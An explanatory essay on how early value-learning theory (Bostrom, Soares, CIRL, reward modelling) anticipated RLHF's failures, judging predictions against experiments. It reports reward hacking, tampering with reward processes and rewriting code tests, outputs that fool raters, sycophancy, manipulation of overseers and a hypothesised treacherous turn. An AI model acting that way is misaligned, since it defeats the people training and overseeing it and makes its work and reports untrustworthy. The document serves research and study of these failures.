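# What early value learning theory foresaw and missed about reinforcement learning from human feedback

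## Value learning, RLHF and how to judge a prediction

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want instead of writing its goal by hand. The system can learn from what people do, what they say, or which of two results they pick. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known practical version. People compare a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the model towards outputs this network scores highly. Researchers worked out much of the early theory of value learning between 2014 and 2019, before RLHF had shaped any widely used assistant, and much of what they wrote was warnings. Several years of experiments and deployed products now make it possible to check those warnings.

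### Why machines should learn their goals

The theory began with a programming difficulty. In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people, Bostrom (2014) imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language contains "happiness" as a basic term. If the programmer defines it through enjoyment or human nature, those terms need definitions too, until everything is expressed in mathematical operators and memory addresses. Bostrom called the wider task the value-loading problem. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading guide to the book, lists hand-coding, artificial selection and reinforcement learning among the approaches he considered.

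A rough definition will not do either, for a reason Russell (2014) gave in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective mentions only k of them, it will often drive the rest to extreme values, since the objective does not constrain them. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this to a real proposal. In 2001 Bill Hibbard had suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building a more intelligent system to take whatever actions would produce the most recognised happiness. Soares objected that the easiest way to get a high count would be to build a vast number of small animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser. If the dolls were forbidden,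 the next easiest way might be to give people drugs or directly stimulate their brains' pleasure centres. Hibbard had conceded the flaw by 2012. Like RLHF, his proposal combines a learned score with an optimiser of that score.

Soares still favoured learning over hand-coding, by analogy with vision, where engineers can train a network to pick out cats in a video even though nobody can write a rule that does it. But a trained system can learn the wrong thing. Soares retold a parable about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden in woods but had actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the pictures with and without tanks had been taken in different weather. A value learner could make the same sort of mistake, and people might not notice until it mattered. Soares therefore wanted a system that could find the gaps in its training data and ask its operators about them.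 But a system that models its operators, and can act on them, might also rate highly actions that make their preferences easier to satisfy. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, looked for design requirements that would rule out such manipulation.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and the cooperative game

One technique for learning goals, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), had existed since around 2000. It takes a record of behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. For example, a program that watches someone make coffee every morning might infer that coffee has a high reward.

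The inference needs an assumption about how wants turn into actions. The simplest is that people act optimally. A softer version treats the person as "noisily expert", meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so people often make small mistakes and seldom make serious ones. Either way, many different reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and the algorithm needs some further rule to choose among them. Soares raised another limit with an example in which an operator asks a machine to hide a friend who is in danger. The machine can take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend, report success and spend the savings on the operator. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second outcome as it appears to them, though almost nobody would prefer it if they knew what had happened.

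*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in IRL as a way to build helpful machines. The first is easy to fix. A robot that adopts the human's reward function as its own will want coffee for itself instead of fetching it for the human. The second is more fundamental. IRL assumes that the human acts as if unobserved, which leaves out explaining, demonstrating, asking and correcting.

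Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game for a human and a robot. A parameter θ, which only the human observes, describes what the human values. At each step both players see the state of the world s, choose actions a_H and a_R, and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The robot therefore has to work out what the human values. It starts with a probability distribution over θ, called its belief, and updates it as it watches the human act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can do as well as possible even if the robot chooses its actions using only the current state and this belief.

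In their toy example of this planning, a human and a robot make paperclips, each worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples. A human who considers only immediate reward makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that θ is below one half, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.1 on the second.

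With a robot of this kind, the human does best to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The best teacher therefore departs from the behaviour the robot assumes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to do the same.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an Arbital essay by Paul Christiano, later the first author of the best-known early RLHF paper, distinguishes two kinds of value learning by how much the machine learns. An ambitious value learner learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing the person's goals if they died tomorrow, or rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want if humanity vanished. A narrow value learner learns more immediate aims, such as scheduling an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing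 anyone or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. Christiano's impression was that researchers concerned with AI safety mostly had the ambitious version in mind, and more practically minded researchers the narrow one.

Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) defined the ambitious version more precisely as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what people care about, so that a more capable system can maximise it and do better for people than they could do themselves. Shah offered this as a way to define good behaviour and set aside how to compute it, so he allowed unlimited computing power and data, including data from simulated lives with false memories. These assumptions leave out some ordinary engineering hazards. A real system may act on its estimate of the utility function before the estimate is accurate enough, or meet situations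 unlike those it learned from.

Christiano thought safety researchers had dismissed narrow learning too quickly. People have fairly clear intermediate goals, such as keeping effective control of the AI systems they use, and a machine could learn and serve those goals without settling what a good future looks like. The main doubt, which Christiano also stated, is that a sufficiently clever machine will produce plans no human would have thought of, and understanding people's everyday aims may not be enough to judge them.

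RLHF is near the narrow end of value learning. Raters judge a short clip or a single answer and are not asked to rank possible civilisations. An argument that ambitious value learning is impossible therefore doesn't count against RLHF without an extra step.

### How RLHF works

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a standard recipe for training language assistants. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text from the internet, and train it on example questions and answers until it reliably responds to requests. They then collect people's comparisons of outputs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the assistant, now called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

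To collect comparisons, developers give the model a prompt x and sample two outputs, y and y′, and a rater picks the better one. The outputs can differ because a language model assigns a probability to every possible text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the same method with video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

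The reward model r takes an output and returns one number. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers the first output:

P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The gap between two players' chess ratings predicts who will win in a similar way. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P(chosen over rejected) across all the comparisons. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

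The formula also assumes that people make random errors, and make them more often when the choice is close, like the "noisily expert" human in IRL. Christiano and colleagues thought this too generous, since real raters sometimes slip even when the better clip is obvious. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater picks at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95% however far apart the scores are.

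In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples outputs from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. For language models, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and E is the average over prompts and over the outputs that π gives. The term KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy comes to favour text that the old model would rarely have written. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this expression exactly has a simple form:

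π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The resulting policy is the old model with every output reweighted by its score. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its relative odds rise by a factor of about 7 when β = 0.5 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The penalty matters because the reward model has learned from a limited range of outputs, and a policy that moves far from them can over-optimise, raising its score while real quality falls.

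### From Atari games to assistants

People had trained agents with human feedback before 2017, but on simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues showed that the approach could work with deep networks and a manageable amount of feedback. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. On the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat one trained on the real score with a comparable algorithm, apparently because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. On Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than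 an hour of one person's time.

These policies started from random behaviour, so there was no earlier model that a penalty could keep them close to. Instead, the system relied on fresh comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and some agents behaved bizarrely. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over.

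Lambert dates RLHF's move to language models to between 2019 and 2022, with work on summarising text, following instructions and answering questions from web pages. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the three-stage recipe in 2022, and ChatGPT made RLHF famous at the end of that year. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in May 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. From late 2024 developers added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose answers a program can check. By 2026 RLHF was one part of a longer training process, though it still dominates the part that deals with preferences, which mostly concern tone, style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

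### The theorists' agent and the trained policy

Christiano and colleagues called their method a specific instance of CIRL in which the human may act only by stating preferences. That is a fair description of what the human and the learner each know, but not of how the learner works. The robot in CIRL makes every decision using a probability distribution over human values, so it can work out that a question would be informative, or that an action would be a mistake under some values it has not yet ruled out. An RLHF policy has no such distribution built in. Training has shifted its parameters towards outputs that scored well, usually against one fixed estimate of reward, and the reward model is normally not used once the policy is deployed.

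The 2017 system did make limited use of uncertainty. It trained three reward models and showed raters the clips on which the models disagreed most. But it trained the policy only on the average of their predicted rewards, and on some tasks choosing clips by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing them at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once the human stops providing information, the best a robot can do in their model is to maximise the average reward under its beliefs. Acting on a single estimate can therefore be consistent with the theory. RLHF departs from the theory earlier, while people are still giving feedback and a planning agent could ask, wait or probe. The estimates also differ, because the theory averages over every set of values the evidence allows, while a reward model is normally one network's best fit. *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert's chapter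 in the textbook, observes that a single score compresses many dimensions of preference, and that the RLHF literature rarely mentions IRL although the two are closely related. Lambert attributes that omission to the engineering route by which a stable method emerged.

Because of this difference, only some of the old arguments apply directly to RLHF. Arguments that assume only an optimiser and a flawed score, like Russell's point about neglected variables, apply unchanged. Others concern an agent that foresees what its teacher will tell it and acts on that foresight. Applying these to RLHF requires showing that training on a score would produce a policy that behaves this way.

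### What counts as a successful prediction

The first test of a prediction is whether its author published it before the evidence appeared. MIRI's *New report* (2015) dates the release of Soares's paper to 29 January 2015, more than two years before the Atari experiments. But an early date is not enough if the idea was already widely known. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 1975 management article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, set to design an oscillating circuit, built a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. Value learning theorists deserve credit for what they added to this earlier work.

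A prediction should also name a mechanism, because "something will go wrong with the reward" will come true of almost any system. For the prediction to count as correct, the failure must happen through that mechanism. Suppose a theorist expects an agent to deceive its teacher as part of a plan, and a model later flatters users because raters liked flattery. The theorist has foreseen the outcome but not its cause. This matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about the other.

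The last test is whether the warning changed practice. A correct warning may have been useless if engineers ran into the problem on their own and fixed it by trial and error. It may also have prevented the failure, in which case the absence of the failure is weak evidence against the person who gave the warning.

The first three tests determine the verdict, and the fourth assesses how useful the warning was to people building systems. A prediction is borne out if it came before the evidence, named a mechanism, and the predicted failure then arose through that mechanism. It is partly borne out if the failure arose by another route, or only where researchers had set out to provoke it, or if one part of the prediction held and another did not. It is wrong if the conditions it specified came about, people looked for the failure, and it was absent. It is untested if those conditions have not come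 about or nobody has looked. Claims about a machine that maximises an explicit utility function for everything people care about are untested, because nobody has built one.

The endless Pong rallies are a small test of Russell's 2014 prediction. The prediction came first and named a mechanism, an objective that leaves out something people care about. The learned reward left out scoring points, and the agent neglected scoring. Russell did not foresee that this gap would arise because the comparisons covered only early play. Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom and Russell on misaligned objectives in their introduction, but their own experiment showed the need for continuing feedback, so the prediction's influence on practice is hard to establish. On this evidence alone, the prediction was partly borne out, because the failure appeared in a version of the system from which the researchers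 had deliberately removed a safeguard.

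## The case that the theory foresaw the failures of RLHF

The endless Pong rallies matched a warning that safety researchers had published the year before. Some researchers think theorists likewise described most of RLHF's faults years before engineers met them in language assistants. In their 32-author survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wrote that "RLHF offers new capabilities but faces many old problems". The best evidence for this view is a series of warnings published in 2016, 2017 and 2018.

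### Reward hacking and oversight, 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted to discuss accidents in ordinary machine learning without relying on superintelligence scenarios. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it may make more of them. In both cases the robot satisfies the formal objective but defeats its purpose, which they called reward hacking.

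Amodei and colleagues listed several causes of reward hacking, one of which describes a reward model quite exactly. They wrote that a learned reward function over a large space of inputs may be open to hacking if it takes pathologically high values along even one dimension. Language models later showed a very similar failure. Casper and colleagues, citing experiments from 2019 and 2020, report that models trained without a penalty for drifting from the original model often learned to write nonsense that scored well. Another cause was Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Heavy use of bleach normally goes with a clean office, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Amodei and colleagues also noted that some physical device has to compute the reward, and that a capable agent could tamper with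 it. If a person is part of that process, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated oversight as a separate problem. In its example, a cleaning robot's owners want an office that would please them after a few hours' inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training episode, so training has to use signals that are quicker to collect, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, and these reward the robot for hiding the mess. RLHF has the same problem, since raters judge an answer by reading it and usually don't learn what happened to someone who acted on it. Amodei and colleagues hoped to solve this by letting the agent request a small number of thorough evaluations, which would teach it that sweeping dirt under the rug earns less reward. That works only if the thorough evaluations are reliable.

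Most of these claims describe things that might happen, but two were specific enough to test. The first was that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Casper and colleagues report that in 2022 Pan and colleagues tested agents of different ability in a suite of environments and found that the more capable ones were more likely to hack their rewards. This evidence partly supports the prediction, since the trend was in the expected direction but the environments were meant for studying reward hacking.

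The other claim was that designers could keep an agent from influencing its own reward function by training that function in advance and then freezing it, but they would lose the chance to correct it and might create new vulnerabilities. A year later, the Pong agent, trained only on comparisons collected at the start, ran into this problem. Two of the people who had issued the warning, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, also worked on the experiment.

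### What the builders reported in 2017

In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), its announcement of the Atari and robotics results, OpenAI warned that the method could be only as good as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like. It also described a robot learning to grasp objects that moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to the rater to be holding something. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the display, which helped raters judge depth.

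This had already been observed in robots, but for language assistants it was a prediction, made five years early. It came with a mechanism, which is that a policy will exploit whatever the raters cannot see. Raters approved of clips in which the robot's hand blocked the view, and training made such clips more frequent, so the robot did not need a plan to deceive anyone. This example therefore supports those who expected raters to be fooled, but gives little support to those who expected an agent to work out that fooling raters was a good strategy.

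Some early failures were of a different kind. DeepMind (2017), OpenAI's partner in the work, reported that the system "failed to work at all" on Breakout and Qbert.

### The reward modelling agenda, 2018

The most detailed warnings came from advocates of the method. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed extending the 2017 method, which it called reward modelling, to harder tasks, and listed five challenges. Feedback might be too expensive. The reward model might be wrong about situations unlike its training data. The agent might hack the reward. Some mistakes, such as sending an email that an assistant should never send, might be too harmful to allow even once during training. Finally, the agent might not pursue the reward it was given, even if that reward was correct. The paper called this last problem the reward-result gap, the difference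 between the reward model and the reward function that a perfect version of IRL would infer from the agent's behaviour.

In 2018, Leike and colleagues divided reward hacking into gaming, where the agent exploits an error in the reward function, and tampering, where it interferes with the process that produces the reward. That process includes the human feedback, and here they cited Armstrong's 2015 paper on manipulation. They illustrated gaming with an experiment that Ibarz and colleagues published the same year. Ibarz and colleagues took the best reward model from an Atari run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed. Leike and colleagues wrote that gaming was possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

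"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) was still fairly hopeful. It assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. Where people could not evaluate results unaided, previously trained agents would help. For example, someone training an agent to write a fantasy novel could use other agents to summarise the plot and check the grammar. The paper also suggested that alignment might become easier with agents that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation from a broad range of tasks. Language models trained on much of the internet are roughly this kind of agent, so at least some of the 2018 literature had considered the possibility behind Matthew Barnett's later criticism that theorists overestimated how hard human values would be to specify.

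Early value learning theorists deliberately left out the large question of whose preferences the agent should follow and how to combine the preferences of different people.

### Matching the warnings to RLHF's known limits

Casper and colleagues sorted RLHF's problems by the stage at which they arise. They described ten problems with human feedback, five with the reward model, six with the policy, and two with training the reward model and policy together. They judged 13 of the 23 to be tractable, meaning that better methods could address them within RLHF. They judged the other ten to be fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF.

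The fundamental limitations are the better test of the theory's foresight, because they are supposed to follow from the method itself. Formal work on some of them existed before 2020. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's values from their irrationality. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues analysed agents that tamper with their rewards, and Turner and colleagues began proving results about power-seeking. The table gives an early statement of each limitation where one exists.

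| Fundamental limitation | Early statement | What kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge difficult tasks badly | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Named problem with suggested remedies |
| Outputs can mislead raters | Armstrong, 2015; OpenAI, 2017 | Theoretical analysis; observed case |
| Good feedback is expensive | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Warning |
| Richer feedback is less efficient to collect | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Measurement with clips of different lengths |
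| A reward function represents one person's values poorly | Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018 | Proof of a related result |
| One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Question raised and set aside |
| Reward models generalise badly | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Observed case in Atari games |
| Optimising an imperfect reward leads to hacking | Russell, 2014; Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Warning with a mechanism |
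| Policies can fail in new situations despite correct rewards | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Warning |
| Optimal agents tend to seek power | Turner and colleagues, 2019 | Proof |

Nine of the ten failures have a recognisable precursor in the early theory, which is a good record. The exception, the diversity of human preferences, turned out to matter. In three RLHF projects that Casper and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. A standard reward model treats such disagreement as noise, so it favours the majority's preferences. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) credits Chakraborty and colleagues with proving that a single reward cannot capture such varied preferences. That proof came in 2024, long after RLHF was in wide use.

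A match in the table can also be loose, as it is for the limits of simple feedback. Suppose a rater always scores actions of type A as 1, and scores actions of type B as 10 in 40% of cases but overlooks their value in the other 60% and scores them 0. The rater will prefer A in most comparisons, although B averages 4 even by the rater's own scores. Casper and colleagues use this example to show that comparisons favour policies that usually do well over policies that do well on average. The 2017 researchers had noticed only that longer clips gave more information per comparison and less per frame. Their finding reflects the same trade-off between richness and efficiency, but nobody could have predicted this distortion from it.

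Several of the 13 tractable problems have no clear precedent in the early theory. Raters paid by the example cut corners, and some may have a chatbot do their work. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's answers, and the model's earlier training on internet text leaves biases that survive RLHF. These problems come from hiring a workforce and starting from a language model, while the theorists usually pictured one person teaching one agent.

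The match also deserves a little less weight because Dragan and Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote CIRL, advised on the 2023 survey, as did David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2018 agenda. People tend to find that failures fit the categories they helped invent. But the survey also reports experiments that do not depend on those categories. In one, by Saunders and colleagues in 2022, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

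### What later surveys add

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extended the subject to models trained on ratings from other AI systems or on answers that a program can check. It describes four levels of exploitation. At the lowest, a model pads its answers or agrees with the user because doing so raises its score. At the second, it produces reasoning that looks sound but did not lead to the answer. At the third, it exploits the particular biases of its judge. At the highest, it changes the environment that measures its performance, for instance by rewriting the tests that check its code.

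The older warnings were right about the top level, tampering. In 2018, Leike and colleagues called the existing examples somewhat contrived and said tampering might never be a problem in practice. However, the typical cases now involve coding agents and automatic tests, so they are stronger evidence about training on rewards in general than about human feedback.

The theory did less well at the lowest level. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates failures that RLHF inherits from reinforcement learning, such as reward hacking, from failures specific to language, such as sycophancy and long-windedness. The closest example to sycophancy on the 2016 list was the robot that gets credit when its user seems happy. So the theorists identified the general fault, but not the two forms that chatbot users would notice most.

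### RLHF as a first step

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended the decision to develop RLHF and wrote that it was never supposed to be the whole solution. Christiano had thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible approach was to have people evaluate a model's actions and train it to do what they rated highly, but had also expected simple versions to run into two problems. The first is that consequences are hard to evaluate. The second is that a system might behave well until it could do serious damage, and then turn harmful too fast for anyone to correct it. Christiano, like others in the field, calls this a treacherous turn.

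Before 2017, though, most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took no interest in these deeper problems. Building RLHF would show that such training was practical and provide components for more ambitious schemes in which AI systems help people make those judgements. If that was the plan, RLHF's inventor expected its failures.

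The 2016 and 2017 documents support Christiano's 2023 recollection, which alone would be weak evidence of what he believed in 2015. He co-authored both *Concrete Problems* and the OpenAI announcement with the robot hand. Other expectations were less accurate. Christiano had hoped to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but the team finished its first one in 2019. In the comments, a critic argued that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success and thereby set off an enormous wave of investment, and recalled that Christiano had thought such a large effect unlikely. Christiano replied that the chat format, easy access and the public's ignorance of earlier progress mattered far more, and that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

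### What the Berkeley group was trying to do

Another defence of the theorists is that critics have blamed them for a plan they never had. Rohin Shah made this complaint in the comments on *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal for applying IRL to more realistic settings. Shah was then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. He was annoyed at how often he had to deny that CHAI meant to run IRL and obtain "the one true utility function", and wrote that "we aren't even investigating that plan".

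Another participant replied that Russell's articles gave this impression, and quoted one from November 2018. Shah agreed that it sounded that way, but he did not think it was Russell's plan, partly because Russell's machine is supposed to remain uncertain about what people want. If Shah was right, CHAI was partly responsible for the misunderstanding, but proofs that IRL cannot recover a person's true values are no objection to its work. The fact that RLHF has never recovered such values is not a failure of CHAI's work either.

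The same discussion contains an argument for applying theory about idealised agents to real ones. A competent agent needs a fairly accurate picture of the world, and an ideal reasoner that updates correctly on evidence would arrive at a similar one. So if an idea is unsafe when an ideal reasoner carries it out, a real system based on that idea will probably be either incompetent or unsafe in the same way. Shah was unconvinced, because he doubted that one should divide an agent into goals, a model of the world and a planner. RLHF gives his doubt some support, since its policy is not divided into those parts. Each prediction about an ideal agent therefore needs its own evidence before anyone applies it to a chatbot.

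### How ideas travelled between the groups

The theorists and the engineers overlapped a good deal. Christiano was at Berkeley when *Concrete Problems* appeared and joined OpenAI in 2017. Amodei went from Google Brain to OpenAI, where he persuaded Christiano to test the method on real people's feedback without trying simulated feedback first. Geoffrey Irving, who started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018 to fine-tune language models, later left for DeepMind, while Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. The 2018 agenda, written mostly at DeepMind, cites Soares of MIRI, the Berkeley paper on CIRL, and Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford.

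Communication was still patchy. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that a machine could not learn human values without a correct account of human irrationality. A commenter pointed out that even then the data might not settle what people value. People who act as if they like apples might like them, or might dislike them and be acting irrationally. Christiano had already published on this. Armstrong was annoyed to have rediscovered the same ideas, called it "a failure of communication", and said that reading everything Christiano and MIRI wrote seemed unfeasible. Christiano replied that reading basically everything anyone wrote about controlling AI took less than ten minutes a day.

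In the same thread Wei Dai, a regular participant in these debates, asked whether the people proposing CIRL understood such difficulties or just wanted to publish something that looked like progress. Another commenter answered that they did understand, and that Hadfield-Menell was planning work on inferring a person's goals and psychology together. This helps the theorists' record, but it also shows how much of the theory was in conversation rather than in papers. Dai worried that policymakers and other researchers would be misled by papers that left the difficulties out. Shah later said that CHAI's students seldom explained their views on the forum because they expected readers with different assumptions to miss the point, and because forum posts did little for an academic career.

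Many of the same people wrote the 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2023 papers, so their agreement is closer to one school repeating its view than to several independent forecasts. But the overlap also meant that people who gave the warnings could act on them. Amodei and Christiano warned about frozen reward functions, then helped build a system that kept collecting feedback during training.

### What the theory ruled out

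Lists this long were bound to contain some correct predictions. Leike and colleagues said that any of their five challenges might prevent reward modelling from scaling, but also that success was possible, so neither outcome would have contradicted them. Many of the dangers also affect other safety techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven techniques for seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. Predicting that RLHF will have a problem that most of its rivals share is useful, but it shows little insight into RLHF in particular.

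Even the central claim about reward hacking can be too flexible to test. If it predicts only that the score and the goal will diverge at some point, it cannot be proved wrong until someone specifies that point. Wang and colleagues describe hacking as an inevitable result of reducing complicated human aims to a simple score and optimising it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations and safety diverge, argues instead that when a model's score improves, the outcomes people want may improve, stay the same or get worse, and researchers have to measure which. This seems the better starting point, since RLHF did make assistants more useful.

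The warnings make stronger predictions when they compare two situations, because each comparison rules out its opposite. A frozen reward model should be easier to exploit than one that receives fresh feedback, more capable agents should exploit their rewards more often, and raters who see less should be easier to fool. The Pong and Ibarz experiments support the first prediction, Pan's results support the second, and the robot hand, with its white lines, gives a little evidence for the third.

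Early writers also worried about how much feedback the method would need, which proved less of an obstacle than many had expected. This problem came first on the 2018 list, and before 2017 it had been a common reason for dismissing the whole approach. Yet the 2017 experiments used fairly little feedback, and Dung and Mai describe RLHF as a default ingredient of language models that adds only a moderate cost. Good judgements of difficult work are still expensive, but the quantity of feedback required did not stop the method. Christiano argues in his retrospective that much earlier alignment work was needed only if RLHF required impossibly large amounts of feedback, and that this work did not address the important ways in which RLHF fails.

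## The case that the theory prepared for the wrong problem

Christiano's complaint about wasted effort concerned the supply of feedback. Other critics argue more broadly that the theorists spent years on the problem of telling a machine what people value, and that language models then largely removed this problem as a by-product of learning to predict text. The researcher Matthew Barnett has made this case most carefully. He directed it at Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known thinker, and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares, who wrote the 2015 paper on value learning, and Rob Bensinger. All three replied that Barnett had misunderstood which problem they considered hard.

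### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, rejected as unfair the common claim that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, refuted MIRI because it understood human values. MIRI's researchers, he argued, had never said that an advanced machine would fail to understand what people value, and they had always expected that making it care would also be difficult. But MIRI had described another task between understanding and caring, called value identification or value specification, which is to obtain an explicit function that takes any outcome and returns its value. A machine that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. With an explicit function, people could check the answers and, in principle, connect the function to a powerful optimiser.

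Barnett's first premise is that MIRI expected this function to be hard to obtain, mainly because human values are so complex. The second is that GPT-4 came close to providing it. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he meant instead of what he literally asked. Developers could therefore ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use the answer as the function's output. The third premise is that the function only needs to roughly match an ordinary person's judgement. Barnett concluded that value specification had turned out easier than MIRI had portrayed, and that MIRI should become more optimistic about alignment as a whole. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that anyone had completely solved the specification problem.

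For the third premise, Barnett relied on a parable from Yudkowsky (2007), *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which a device called the Outcome Pump brings about any outcome its owner can specify. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device does not accept English, so the owner selects her body with a scanner and asks for it to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her shattered body into the air. To rule out such results, the owner would have to specify that she survives, that she is unhurt, that the rescue does not traumatise her, and so on, until the wish contained "an entire human morality". But Yudkowsky also wrote that a finite message could describe every judgement the owner would make. Barnett inferred that a machine with an ordinary person's judgement would have been good enough.

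Barnett's evidence for the second premise was mostly his own experience of GPT-4, not a systematic test. Even so, when he wrote that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at picking out what is worth pursuing, Soares answered that this was not where they disagreed.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had missed a step in the argument. The parable shows that a description of human values must be long. He argued that this matters because someone has to get the whole description into the machine's preferences, and a long description is harder to install correctly than a single bit. In his view, getting it into the machine's predictions is a separate and easier job. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need them but would not work any better with them. In May 2024 he added a note to the parable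 saying that it was about the complexity of values and had never been about what a machine could understand.

Bensinger argued that preferences should be harder to instil than beliefs because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. If a machine reasons badly about chemistry, its predictions fail, and correcting the fault will probably improve its reasoning about economics too. If it is indifferent to human welfare, its predictions about both subjects may be just as accurate.

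Another participant objected that developers can choose which errors training penalises. If half of a model's training examples reward it for doing the right thing, then doing the wrong thing is penalised as much as a false prediction. This is a good objection, and RLHF is an example of such training. However, the objection holds only where developers can recognise the right thing and reward it. Elsewhere, a false belief still leads the machine to make mistakes, but a bad preference may bring it no penalty.

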